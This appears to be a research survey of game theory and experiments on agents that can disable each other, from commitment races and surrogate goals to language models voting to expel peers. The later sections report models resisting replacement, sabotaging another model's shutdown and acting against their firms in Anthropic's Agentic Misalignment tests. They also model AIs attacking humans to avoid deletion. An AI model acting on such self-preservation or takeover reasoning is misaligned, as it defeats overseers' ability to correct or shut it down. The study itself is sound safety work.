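An agent may show one program and run another. Suppose B shows A a peaceful program but runs one that attacks. B gets 5 if A's inspectors miss the fraud, but only 1 if they catch it, because then both attack. If the probability of being caught is v, B averages 5 − 4v from fraud, compared with 3 from honest restraint, so B does at least as well by being honest if v is at least 1/2. Reaching that probability may be hard, because the inspectors would have to examine the computers that control B's weapons, including any that B hasn't mentioned.

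Agents may also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program, instead of the other's code, a set of probabilities about which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and with no information the agents were playing the ordinary game.

Even a genuine commitment may not last. A developer who retrains an agent for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove its commitment, so others would need to inspect the agent again after every update. An agent could also keep its own promise while an unbound copy attacks. The commitment therefore has to cover the agent's successors, its copies and any other agents it employs, and others have to be able to find them all.

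Inspection can be dangerous for the agent that allows it. Suppose B's hidden forces have a 50% chance of ruining an attacker, and a 40% chance is enough to deter A. If B opens its code to prove that it is peaceful, and A learns enough about those forces to cut the chance to 30%, B loses its deterrent. B would therefore want a reliable commitment from A before opening its code, but A would want the same from B before opening its own.

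Agents might avoid this by disarming in steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process in which the agents take turns permanently giving up options, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. In Table 1, each agent has only one dangerous option, and whoever gives it up first is defenceless. But if agents can also rule out particular probabilities of attacking, perhaps by adding lines of code one at a time, cooperation is always attainable in theory.

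### Deposits and mediators

Agents that can't trust each other's code may be able to trust a third party. Suppose A and B each place 2.5 in escrow, and the holder returns the deposit only to an agent that shows restraint. In Table 1, attacking a restrained agent then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and attacking an attacker yields −1.5 instead of 1, so restraint is better whatever the other agent does. Any deposit over 2 is enough for a single round, but deterring a patient agent from permanently removing the other takes a much larger deposit, which the agent may not be able to afford.

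A mediator can sometimes change what agents do by promising payments it never has to make. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two agents have to settle on the same format for their negotiations. The method also applies to Table 2, where the only reason to attack is fear. If a mediator promises to pay A 1.5 whenever A shows restraint and B attacks, restraint becomes A's best choice whatever B does. B can work this out, so it shows restraint too and the mediator pays nothing. The promise is less useful to A if A can't collect the money after being removed.

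Mediators can also forbid options. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose AI agents to bargain over a contract, and a platform bans a tool that looks up market prices. The ban raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers one party's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party would have refused it if it could. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can be unfair to those who lose by it and suggest that mediators could be required to leave nobody worse off. The agents may eventually design such arrangements themselves, and *CoopEval* (2026) tests mediators and contracts that language models proposed.

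### Racing to commit

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. Oesterheld told the interviewer Daniel Filan that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, because developers can give an AI any goal or change its code. But he said that more opportunities for good equilibria usually mean more equilibria in general, which makes it harder for agents to settle on one.

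The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

Suppose two agents can share 6 points if they avoid fighting, but get only 1 each if they fight. If neither binds itself, they get 3 each. If only A binds itself to demand 3.6, B does better by accepting the remaining 2.4 than by fighting. If both bind themselves to demand 3.6, they fight. A therefore gains by binding itself if it thinks there is less than a 30% chance that B has already done so. Both agents may wrongly think this, bind themselves and end up fighting.

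A commitment race develops because an agent that sees its rival's commitment before making its own has to give way or fight. An agent can therefore do better by committing early, while it knows very little, than by waiting to learn more. Predicting well may even be a disadvantage, because a less perceptive rival can commit itself and rely on the better predictor to notice and adapt.

Making the demand conditional doesn't obviously help. A could demand 60% unless B has already made an incompatible demand. But B could exploit this by demanding more, so A may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. Transparency has a similar drawback. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that agents may find aggressive commitments more attractive if others can verify them.

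### Extortion and deterrence

An agent that can commit itself to removing others can use that commitment to control them. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If she is bound to carry out the threat, Bob is better off paying. He still chooses what to do, so he keeps much of his agency, but he has little autonomy if she can repeat the threat whenever she likes.

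A deterrent threat looks much the same, since B's hidden forces would also ruin A without benefiting B. But A can avoid ruin just by leaving B alone, whereas Bob has to hand over something he would otherwise have kept.

The distinction between deterrence and extortion depends on a baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests using what each agent would do if it maximised its own utility. But an agent in Table 1 would then attack, so B's threat to retaliate could count as extortion. Gauthier's baseline seems better here, because A is no worse off under B's deterrent threat than if the two had never met. Some cases are still hard to classify. If A threatens to attack unless B stops building weapons, A may be deterring an attack or extorting B's disarmament, depending on what B meant to do with the weapons.

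Giving in also has different consequences. If Bob pays, others learn that threatening him is profitable, whereas A can respond to deterrence by leaving B alone without showing anyone that it will hand over its property.

Bob can also prepare a counterthreat. Suppose he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500 instead of $500.

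Even if Alice and Bob could read each other's source code, it wouldn't be clear who would give in. Alice has no reason to threaten Bob if his code shows that he never pays. But if her code shows that she always carries out her threats, Bob has reason to pay. If both have made these commitments, Alice carries out her threat and both lose.

### Making threats less harmful

Agents may end up carrying out threats that nobody wanted carried out, so it would help if executed threats caused less damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year.

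*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with another example involving Alice and Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he makes it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

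The same device can replace a threat of removal. Suppose A and B each have 3 units of resources, and A demands 1 from B. Removing B would use up 1 of A's units and bring A no benefit. B's agent has a surrogate goal of preventing A from burning 1 of A's own units.

Table 5: a demand backed by a real or a surrogate threat (illustration)

| | A threatens to remove B | A threatens to burn 1 of its own |
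|---|---|---|
| B's agent gives in | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| B's agent refuses and A carries out the threat | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |

If B's agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, A can expect 3.2 whichever threat it makes. B can expect 1.2 if A threatens removal and 2.4 if A threatens to burn its own resources. Switching to the second threat therefore leaves A's bargaining position unchanged and removes B's risk of removal. But B's agent has to treat the burning as if it would leave B with 0. If it acted on B's true payoff of 3, it would always refuse, and A would go back to threatening removal.

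Surrogate goals can't deflect an attack that is profitable in itself. In Table 1, A gains by removing a restrained B, and A would not get the same gain by burning its own resources.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) for people who have representatives play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions.

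*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers a game in which two agents can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. They may be unable to agree on a settlement if each expects the other to swerve. But they can write down their choices and bind themselves to a rule that moves every payoff halfway towards 5. If both write "dare", each now gets −2 on average, because they draw lots and fight only five times in twelve. The higher payoffs at other outcomes are possible because one agent can concede outright, which produces a total of 8 for them to divide. Each agent has the same reasons to dare as before, so they should expect to make the same choices and do better from them.

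If there is no such option, the agents can involve an outside bettor. They agree always to swerve, but if both write "dare", they pay the bettor the 24 points they would have lost in a fight. If each dares one time in six, both do so in one game in 36, so the bettor should be willing to pay up to 2/3 of a point in advance, which the agents share. The payment stays in escrow until both agents have chosen, so that they can't infer from the price how likely the bettor thinks a fight is.

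### Will the threatener accept the substitute?

A may doubt that B's agent cares about A's burned resources, and in Table 5 it has no reason to prefer burning them to removing B. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat use slightly fewer resources. If burning 0.9 worked as well as a removal that uses 1, A could expect 3.24 instead of 3.2. B could also make its agent less likely to give in to real threats, but if A then overlooked the surrogate goal, B would be more likely to be removed.

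Building an agent that responds in the right way is also hard. Oesterheld and colleagues tested older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 101 threat scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers told the models not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Simply telling a model to adopt a surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether it faced a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

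Training a model on examples gave slightly better responses to threats but had larger side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the trained models' behaviour shifted by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method. The tests allowed only two answers, giving in or refusing, so they don't show how well the methods would work against a threatener that kept changing its demands.

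Making conflict less harmful might also encourage agents to demand more. An agent should therefore join a safe Pareto improvement only if the other agent's demands are no higher than they would have been if the first had stayed out. Some researchers want the stricter condition that the demands be the same as if the other agent had known in advance that no improvement would be available. Adopting the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand can discourage inflated demands, because the agent making the decision then really dislikes the surrogate harm.

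### Which improvement?

Several improvements may be possible, and each agent may insist on the one that suits it best, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared different methods on 50,000 random games of each size they studied. Letting agents pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but generally made it harder to agree on one, because the agents could also argue over how to share the gains.

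*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate when their original demands conflict. Under certain conditions, agents can agree on a fallback that leaves each no worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the commitment race, for example, two agents that both demanded 3.6 of the 6 points could fall back to 2.4 each instead of fighting and getting 1 each.

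However, with a fallback of 2.4, an agent would lose nothing by demanding 3.6, since conceding would give it 2.4 anyway. The proposed remedy is to offer the fallback only to an agent that has not raised its demand because of the offer. Checking this requires knowing what the agent's program would have done without the offer, which is harder than checking what it does now. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says that one of the published algorithms makes its offer unconditionally and needs reworking.

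Timing may be the most awkward problem. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, but a commitment race rewards agents for committing to their demands early. Sensible safety rules can also prevent agents from adopting surrogate goals. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the surviving AIs could not adopt one.

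## What artificial agents do when they can disable one another

Theories of restraint usually assume agents that understand their situation and choose well. Artificial agents have to learn to do this. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to repeat those that earn rewards. Others are language models, which learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing and can play a game that is described to them.

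Attacks by language models are harder to interpret than attacks by programs that started out knowing nothing. If such a program learns to attack, attacking probably increased its reward. A language model might attack for the same reason, but it might also be imitating people in its training text or reacting to how the researchers worded the question.

### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two programs play Gathering, a simple video game in which players move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Each apple reappears a fixed time after a player collects it. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so they help the player who fired only by leaving more apples to collect.

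The players were neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers. After 40 million steps of play, networks fired often if they had learned in games where apples were scarce or victims stayed away for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or victims soon returned. In the richest settings, apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, so a network gained nothing by being alone and did not learn to attack.

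More patient networks attacked more. Leibo and colleagues think this is because the benefit of knocking out a rival comes only later, when the attacker can collect apples undisturbed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience favours restraint because the victim comes back and retaliates. Victims come back in Gathering too, but each network chose its moves from what it could currently see, so it could not remember an attack and retaliate later. Without that threat, patience probably just gave more weight to the later apples.

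Larger networks were also more aggressive, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, and larger networks cooperated more. The larger networks' greater ability seems to have helped them learn whichever behaviour was harder, so it did not consistently favour cooperation or aggression.

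To work out what game the networks were playing, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful networks against aggressive ones and averaged their scores. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma had the structure of Table 1. An attacker did better against a peaceful player than two peaceful players did against each other. A peaceful player facing an attacker did worst of all. Two attackers did better than that because they took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

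Leibo and colleagues call the first of these incentives greed and the second fear, though "fear" here is only a difference between two payoffs. Each network treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other expected, so it could not have struck first in anticipation, as Hobbes's people do. One way to separate the two incentives would be to train a network against an opponent that never fires. If the network still learned to attack, its incentive would be to get more apples.

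### Learning to answer an attack

Simple learners do badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each adapts to its opponent's current policy, and because attacking is the best response in any single round, both usually end up always attacking.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed what each agent tries to maximise. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ be agent 1's expected payoff. A simple learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Under the new rule, known as LOLA, agent 1 adjusts θ₁ to raise

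V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 is about to make to its own policy as it learns. That change depends partly on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can choose its behaviour for what it will teach agent 2.

In this version of the game, mutual restraint gives each agent −1 per round and mutual attack gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of simple learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the simple learners. They learned to reciprocate without being programmed to, because an opponent that expects retaliation learns to hold back.

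LOLA also gives an agent some advantage over a simple learner. When the two played each other, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the simple learner −1.54. Both did better than two simple learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues then tested an agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents scored in the same test, so there was no reason to add more layers of anticipation.

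The results were similar but less clear-cut in the Coin Game, which has more complicated moves. A red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for picking up any coin, but lose 2 points when the other agent picks up a coin of their colour. Simple learners took every coin they could reach, which gives both an average score of zero. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

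LOLA assumes that its opponent is a simple learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents meet, and describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. The agents reciprocated despite this mistake. Perhaps more important for the question of removal, an agent that is attacked in these games always gets another turn. LOLA agents learned to retaliate because retaliation could change what the opponent did next, which it could not have done if the first attack had permanently disabled the victim.

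### Extortion that turns into cooperation

Later researchers looked for agents that would learn reciprocity without a built-in theory of how their opponents learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that take in the whole history of a match and can change their play during it. Each match was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. A network played half its training matches against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and it had to infer from the play what kind of opponent it faced.

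These networks ended up cooperating. Weis and colleagues explain why by building up the result in stages. A network that had trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a match and switch to the best response. They then froze that network and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first, exploiting its adaptation to push it into restraint while taking more for itself. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Two extorters with fixed strategies gain nothing from each other, but these could still learn, so each pushed the other towards restraint and both became more cooperative.

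In two other versions of the experiment, cooperation broke down into mutual attack. One left out the fixed strategies, so the networks were under little pressure to become adaptable. The other kept them but told each network at the start what it was facing.

The second result somewhat complicates the idea that transparency promotes restraint. In program games, inspecting the other agent helps because each program can make its own restraint depend on what it finds. Here, the information seems to have removed the need to adapt during the match, and with it the pressure that led to cooperation. The effect of transparency therefore depends on what agents can do with information about each other. Still, these comparisons are unusually good evidence about motives. They show that the networks cooperated because each was vulnerable to pressure from the other, and stopped when the researchers removed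 that vulnerability.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that language models can also influence each other's learning. They used a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, which answered with a single letter for each move. Two copies that each learned after every game of 20 rounds settled into mutual attack. The researchers then had one copy learn only after every five games and showed it a running count of past outcomes. That copy learned to steer its opponent into positions it could exploit, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where both players suffer badly if neither gives way.

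The same method improved coordination in the Stag Hunt, an assurance game like the one in Table 2. So whether the ability to influence a rival leads to exploitation or peace depends on the payoffs. Imitation of human writing can't easily explain these results, because the models changed their behaviour as they earned rewards. But the models were very small and could not reason before answering, and none of the games let one player disable the other.

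### Agents that protect another's choices

The agents described so far all pursued their own rewards. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) instead rewarded one agent, the helper, for giving another, the leader, more choices. The helper did not know what the leader wanted, but the idea was that having more options is useful for almost any goal.

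Their most direct measure counts the different states the leader can reach within a certain number of steps. This resembles empowerment, but the helper can estimate it by watching the leader, without a simulator in which to try out every action. The researchers also used a cheaper measure, based on how unpredictable the leader's next move is:

H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a. The score is highest when every move is equally likely.

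In one task, a closed door separates the leader from an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper gets nothing from the apple. Across three kinds of environment, helpers that maximised the leader's choices helped the leader about as much as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes more.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also report cases where more choice left the leader worse off. This might happen with the measure that takes less computation, because a leader that knows exactly where it is going scores zero even on open ground. A helper could in principle raise the score by keeping the leader undecided.

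Protecting one agent's choices can also harm someone else. The door task has no bystanders, but in the simulated worlds of Yang and colleagues, assistants that served one user often eroded the agency of another person nearby. A designer who wants restraint towards everyone has to include everyone in the reward. Even then, the restraint would not be strategic. Franzmeyer's helper holds the door because doing so increases its reward, and it would do the same for a leader that could never retaliate.

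### Language models in familiar games

Language models are easier to question than other artificial agents because they can explain their choices in words, but their explanations may not be the real reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to be cautious about experiments in which models play simple games. The models' training data probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Their choices can change with wording that doesn't affect the payoffs. They may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

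Many models have not been very good at pursuing goals, and one that cooperates because it hasn't noticed a chance to exploit its opponent looks just like one that cooperates on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends studying particular traits across many different tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Researchers could then use whole games to check predictions based on those traits.

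In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round to try to keep the models from relying on memorised answers. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's were the most willing to return to cooperation after an opponent defected.

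The models' written explanations often discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent seemed to be doing, which is reasonable evidence that the models were responding to the game they were playing. But every model faced the same payoffs, so the differences between developers suggest that training matters as well as incentives. A harder test would describe the familiar game but change the payoffs so that tit-for-tat was a mistake. A model that was only repeating patterns from its training data would probably still reciprocate.

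In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. These results suggest that deterrence may not make models less likely to escalate. But leaders don't often simply back down in novels and strategy papers about nuclear crises, and the models may have been imitating those texts. Running the same crisis with neutral labels, like those McBride and Skaperdas gave their students, would help show how much of the escalation came from the nuclear framing.

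*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies policies that language models write as programs for the Gathering game, in which two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. Researchers can read the programs to see what would trigger an attack. A program that fires at any rival within range is aggressive, however the model's output describes it, while one that fires only after a rival has hit it is retaliating. The program alone can't show why the model wrote it that way.

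### Voting to expel a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to real removal among language models. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 fish per round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. The fish they leave in the lake double, up to a limit. The agents can discuss laws, write them as short programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, redistribute fish or permanently expel an agent.

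Rehm varied how many fish the lake could supply. Under abundance, it could supply 50 per round, more than the 35 that five agents need. Under what he calls duress, the supply fell over time, and all five could survive only by saving some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the supply fell to 28, exactly enough for four. He ran each setting five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The same model played all five agents in each run.

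Under abundance, 75.0% of groups with the power to make laws lasted all twelve rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, although this difference could be due to chance after Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons. Under fatal scarcity, laws barely helped, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation.

Across all three settings, 16.9% of the agents' proposals would have expelled agents named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for such proposals 6% of the time when they would be expelled themselves, and only 18% of the time when they would be spared.

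Only one of the 91 proposed laws that would have expelled two or more named members passed. That is surprising if the agents were calculating. In the coalition theory of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, three of five roughly equal agents would remove the other two. Three agents would have needed 21 of the lake's 28 fish. The agents who would have stayed may have been reluctant to harm the others, feared being next, or failed to see that they would gain. If they feared being next, a believable guarantee against further expulsions should have won more of their votes.

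Poor reasoning explains at least part of it. When Rehm allowed the models to reason at length, laws naming a victim passed 12.9% of the time under fatal scarcity instead of 1.7%, and 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, all by reducing their membership. Giving the group a reserve of 100 fish also raised the number of surviving groups to 11 of 40, but ten of those kept every member. With the reserve, agents hardly ever proposed expulsion. As in Gathering, they had less reason to remove one another when resources were more plentiful.

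### What moved the votes

Rehm also tested voters outside the game. He showed them a single fixed law that would remove either the voter or a peer, and asked for a yes or a no. The voters had no history with one another and did not have to live with the result. He collected 5,760 of these ballots, some with a short note added to the question.

Without a note, the models voted for their own removal on only 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful, 8% under duress, and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. Voters were told under abundance that all five could survive without removing anyone, and under fatal scarcity that four could survive but five could not. The models responded to this information, so the increase isn't clear evidence that self-sacrifice grows with need. Still, self-preservation alone doesn't describe them well, because the law was certain to remove the voter and a purely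 selfish agent would have refused in all three cases. The models also differed widely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never accepted their own removal unless a note encouraged it.

The notes made at least as much difference as the scarcity.

Table 6: how often models approved the same removal law

| Note added to the question | Removing a peer | Removing the voter | Removing the voter, fatal scarcity |
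|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Members have a duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The first two columns average over the three levels of scarcity. A model that accepts its own removal 91% of the time after one note and 2.5% after another does not seem to have a very settled attitude to survival. Rehm adds that the note about duty also includes praise for hard choices and a promise that the group's survival will reward them, so its effect is an upper limit on what an appeal to duty alone could do.

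The due-process note cut approval of removing a peer by 28 points, far more than the warning that the peer would die. The note permitted removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and the law on the ballot met none of these conditions, so the models may have been following a rule rather than respecting the peer's rights. A fairer test would include a law that met the conditions. If approval went back up to 50%, the models were applying the rule; if it stayed low, the mention of due process had made them more protective in general.

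The voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots regardless of the note, including many on which they voted for removal. But the ballot asked them directly about ethical concerns, so it isn't clear how many would have raised one unprompted.

Another test shows that the models took the ballot literally. Rehm used a law from one of the games that expels agents who can't catch enough when fish run low. 8.3% of voters approved the law when it would take effect at once and the ballot named the victim, compared with 54.7% when it would apply only in some future crisis and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters in the future-crisis version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

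Some of this difference is sensible, because delayed laws are less dangerous. In the live games, groups went on to expel somebody after only 24 of 66 such laws, compared with 28 of 31 laws that named a victim immediately. But the lower danger can't explain why voters approved the delayed law about as often when they were its likely victim (55.0%) as when a peer was (54.4%). When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, approval fell to 13.9% when the voter was the victim and 51.3% when a peer was.

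The timing was the same in both versions, so the added name must have made the difference. The voters could have worked out who was at risk from the list of catches on the ballot, and an agent strategically afraid for its own position would surely have checked. These models protected themselves strongly, but mostly when they read that they were the one in danger. The live votes fit this pattern. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, supported its own removal laws 85% of the time when the ballot showed that they would remove a peer and 3% when it showed that they would remove Qwen's own agent.

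In a smaller exploratory test, Rehm added messages that pressured voters about what they said in public, including a personal threat. None of the messages clearly changed how they voted. This is weak evidence that simple fear of reprisal doesn't explain the votes, since only four models took part and the pressure concerned speech rather than votes.

None of this tests whether retaliation produces restraint, because an expelled agent in Rehm's lake never returns and has no allies outside to retaliate for it. The rules could easily be changed to let expelled agents return after three rounds and take fish from whoever voted against them. A strategic voter should then become more cautious about expelling a peer, especially one likely to return strong, while a voter reacting only to the word "removed" would behave much as before.

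### Models that expect to be replaced

Replacement is the form of removal that a deployed model is most likely to read about in its instructions or messages. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave models from several companies office tasks at fictional firms. In some versions, the model learned that the firm planned to replace it, and in others its goals conflicted with the firm's. Either condition alone sometimes led models to act against the firm. When the researchers removed both, the models almost never did.

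Accident or general unreliability probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same models behaved well in nearly the same office. But the comparison doesn't show that they were afraid of anything. Human writing contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and the models may have been continuing that familiar story when a scenario mentioned replacement and offered a way to prevent it. Anthropic also found that Claude misbehaved much more often when it stated that it believed the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with a fiction, although its statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

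Work on newer models suggests that the behaviour persists. Rehm cites Migliarini and colleagues (2026), who report that models favour their own continuation and resist replacement. He also cites Potter and colleagues (2026), who found that models will sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down another model, though they have nothing material at stake.

Self-interest doesn't easily explain the second finding unless the models expected a favour in return. A general dislike of harming other models doesn't explain it well either, at least for the models in Rehm's own study, which were only slightly less willing to remove a peer when told that the peer would die. Imitation and the wording of the task therefore remain serious possibilities.

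Researchers could separate these explanations by changing whether resistance works. Suppose a model learns that it will be replaced and that nothing it does can delay this. If it resists for strategic reasons, it should stop, because resisting now has a downside and no benefit. If it is continuing a familiar story, it might well keep resisting, since characters in stories often fight hardest when they have no chance of winning.

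## Restraint between people and AI systems

An AI system that expects its owner to delete it has a strategic reason to resist, and an owner who expects resistance has a reason to delete it sooner. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this as a game between humans and AIs and propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

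Their argument covers moderately powerful AIs that have goals conflicting with people's and can anticipate what people will do. People can switch off a weak AI, and an overwhelmingly strong one has nothing to fear from them. A moderately powerful AI might win or lose a fight with people.

### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If only 40% of the AI's goals match the owner's, the owner would gain a lot by replacing it with one whose goals match 80%. But an AI can't pursue its goals after its owner has deleted or retrained it, so it has reason to prevent this. Governments would probably side with the owner, which gives the AI reason to disempower people in general. The owner therefore gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone else bears much of the risk.

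Salib and Goldstein use the payoffs of Table 1 multiplied by 1,000. If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An attack here means trying to remove the other side permanently, because anything less invites retaliation. For example, an AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would still face everyone else.

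As in Table 1, each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

### A right not to be deleted

One obvious remedy is to forbid people from deleting AIs or changing their goals without good reason. Salib and Goldstein call such protections basic negative rights. Owners could still make AIs work almost entirely for human purposes.

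Table 7: basic negative rights (AIs' payoff first)

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploited AIs now get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting back. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The only equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and AIs to obey, which leaves both better off than mutual attack would.

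This peace depends on people exploiting AIs. If people left AIs alone instead, the AIs could raise their payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking.

Whether the rights work also depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Without rights, exploited AIs that obeyed would get nothing, so the rights have to transfer at least 1,000 from humans to AIs to make obedience worthwhile. Humans would then get less than the 3,000 they get from leaving obedient AIs alone, so they would leave them alone, and AIs that are left alone will attack. In this model, the rights can work only if a one-sided attack yields more than 4,000.

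AIs might also doubt that their rights will last. Every protection for an AI disadvantages its owner, so the AI can expect people to withdraw the protection when it becomes inconvenient. If people think AIs are growing stronger, they also have a reason to remove it preventively. An AI that expects to lose its rights has the same reason to attack as one that never had rights.

### Anthropic's promises to retired models

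Anthropic has already promised its models something similar. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model and records any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

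Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise to keep the models' weights. Claude models had sometimes resisted replacement in tests, some users were attached to particular models, researchers might want to study old ones, and the models might have interests that matter morally. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) repeats the promise, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement, and adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist.

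Anthropic's promise to store retired models makes retirement reversible. The promise is more believable than the rights in Table 7 because storing a model costs far less than running it, so Anthropic has little reason to break it. But it probably also changes a model's incentives less. A stored model can't act, and one with urgent goals gains little from the chance of being restarted in ten years. Researchers could test whether the promise matters by mentioning it in only some replacement experiments.

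### Trading instead of fighting

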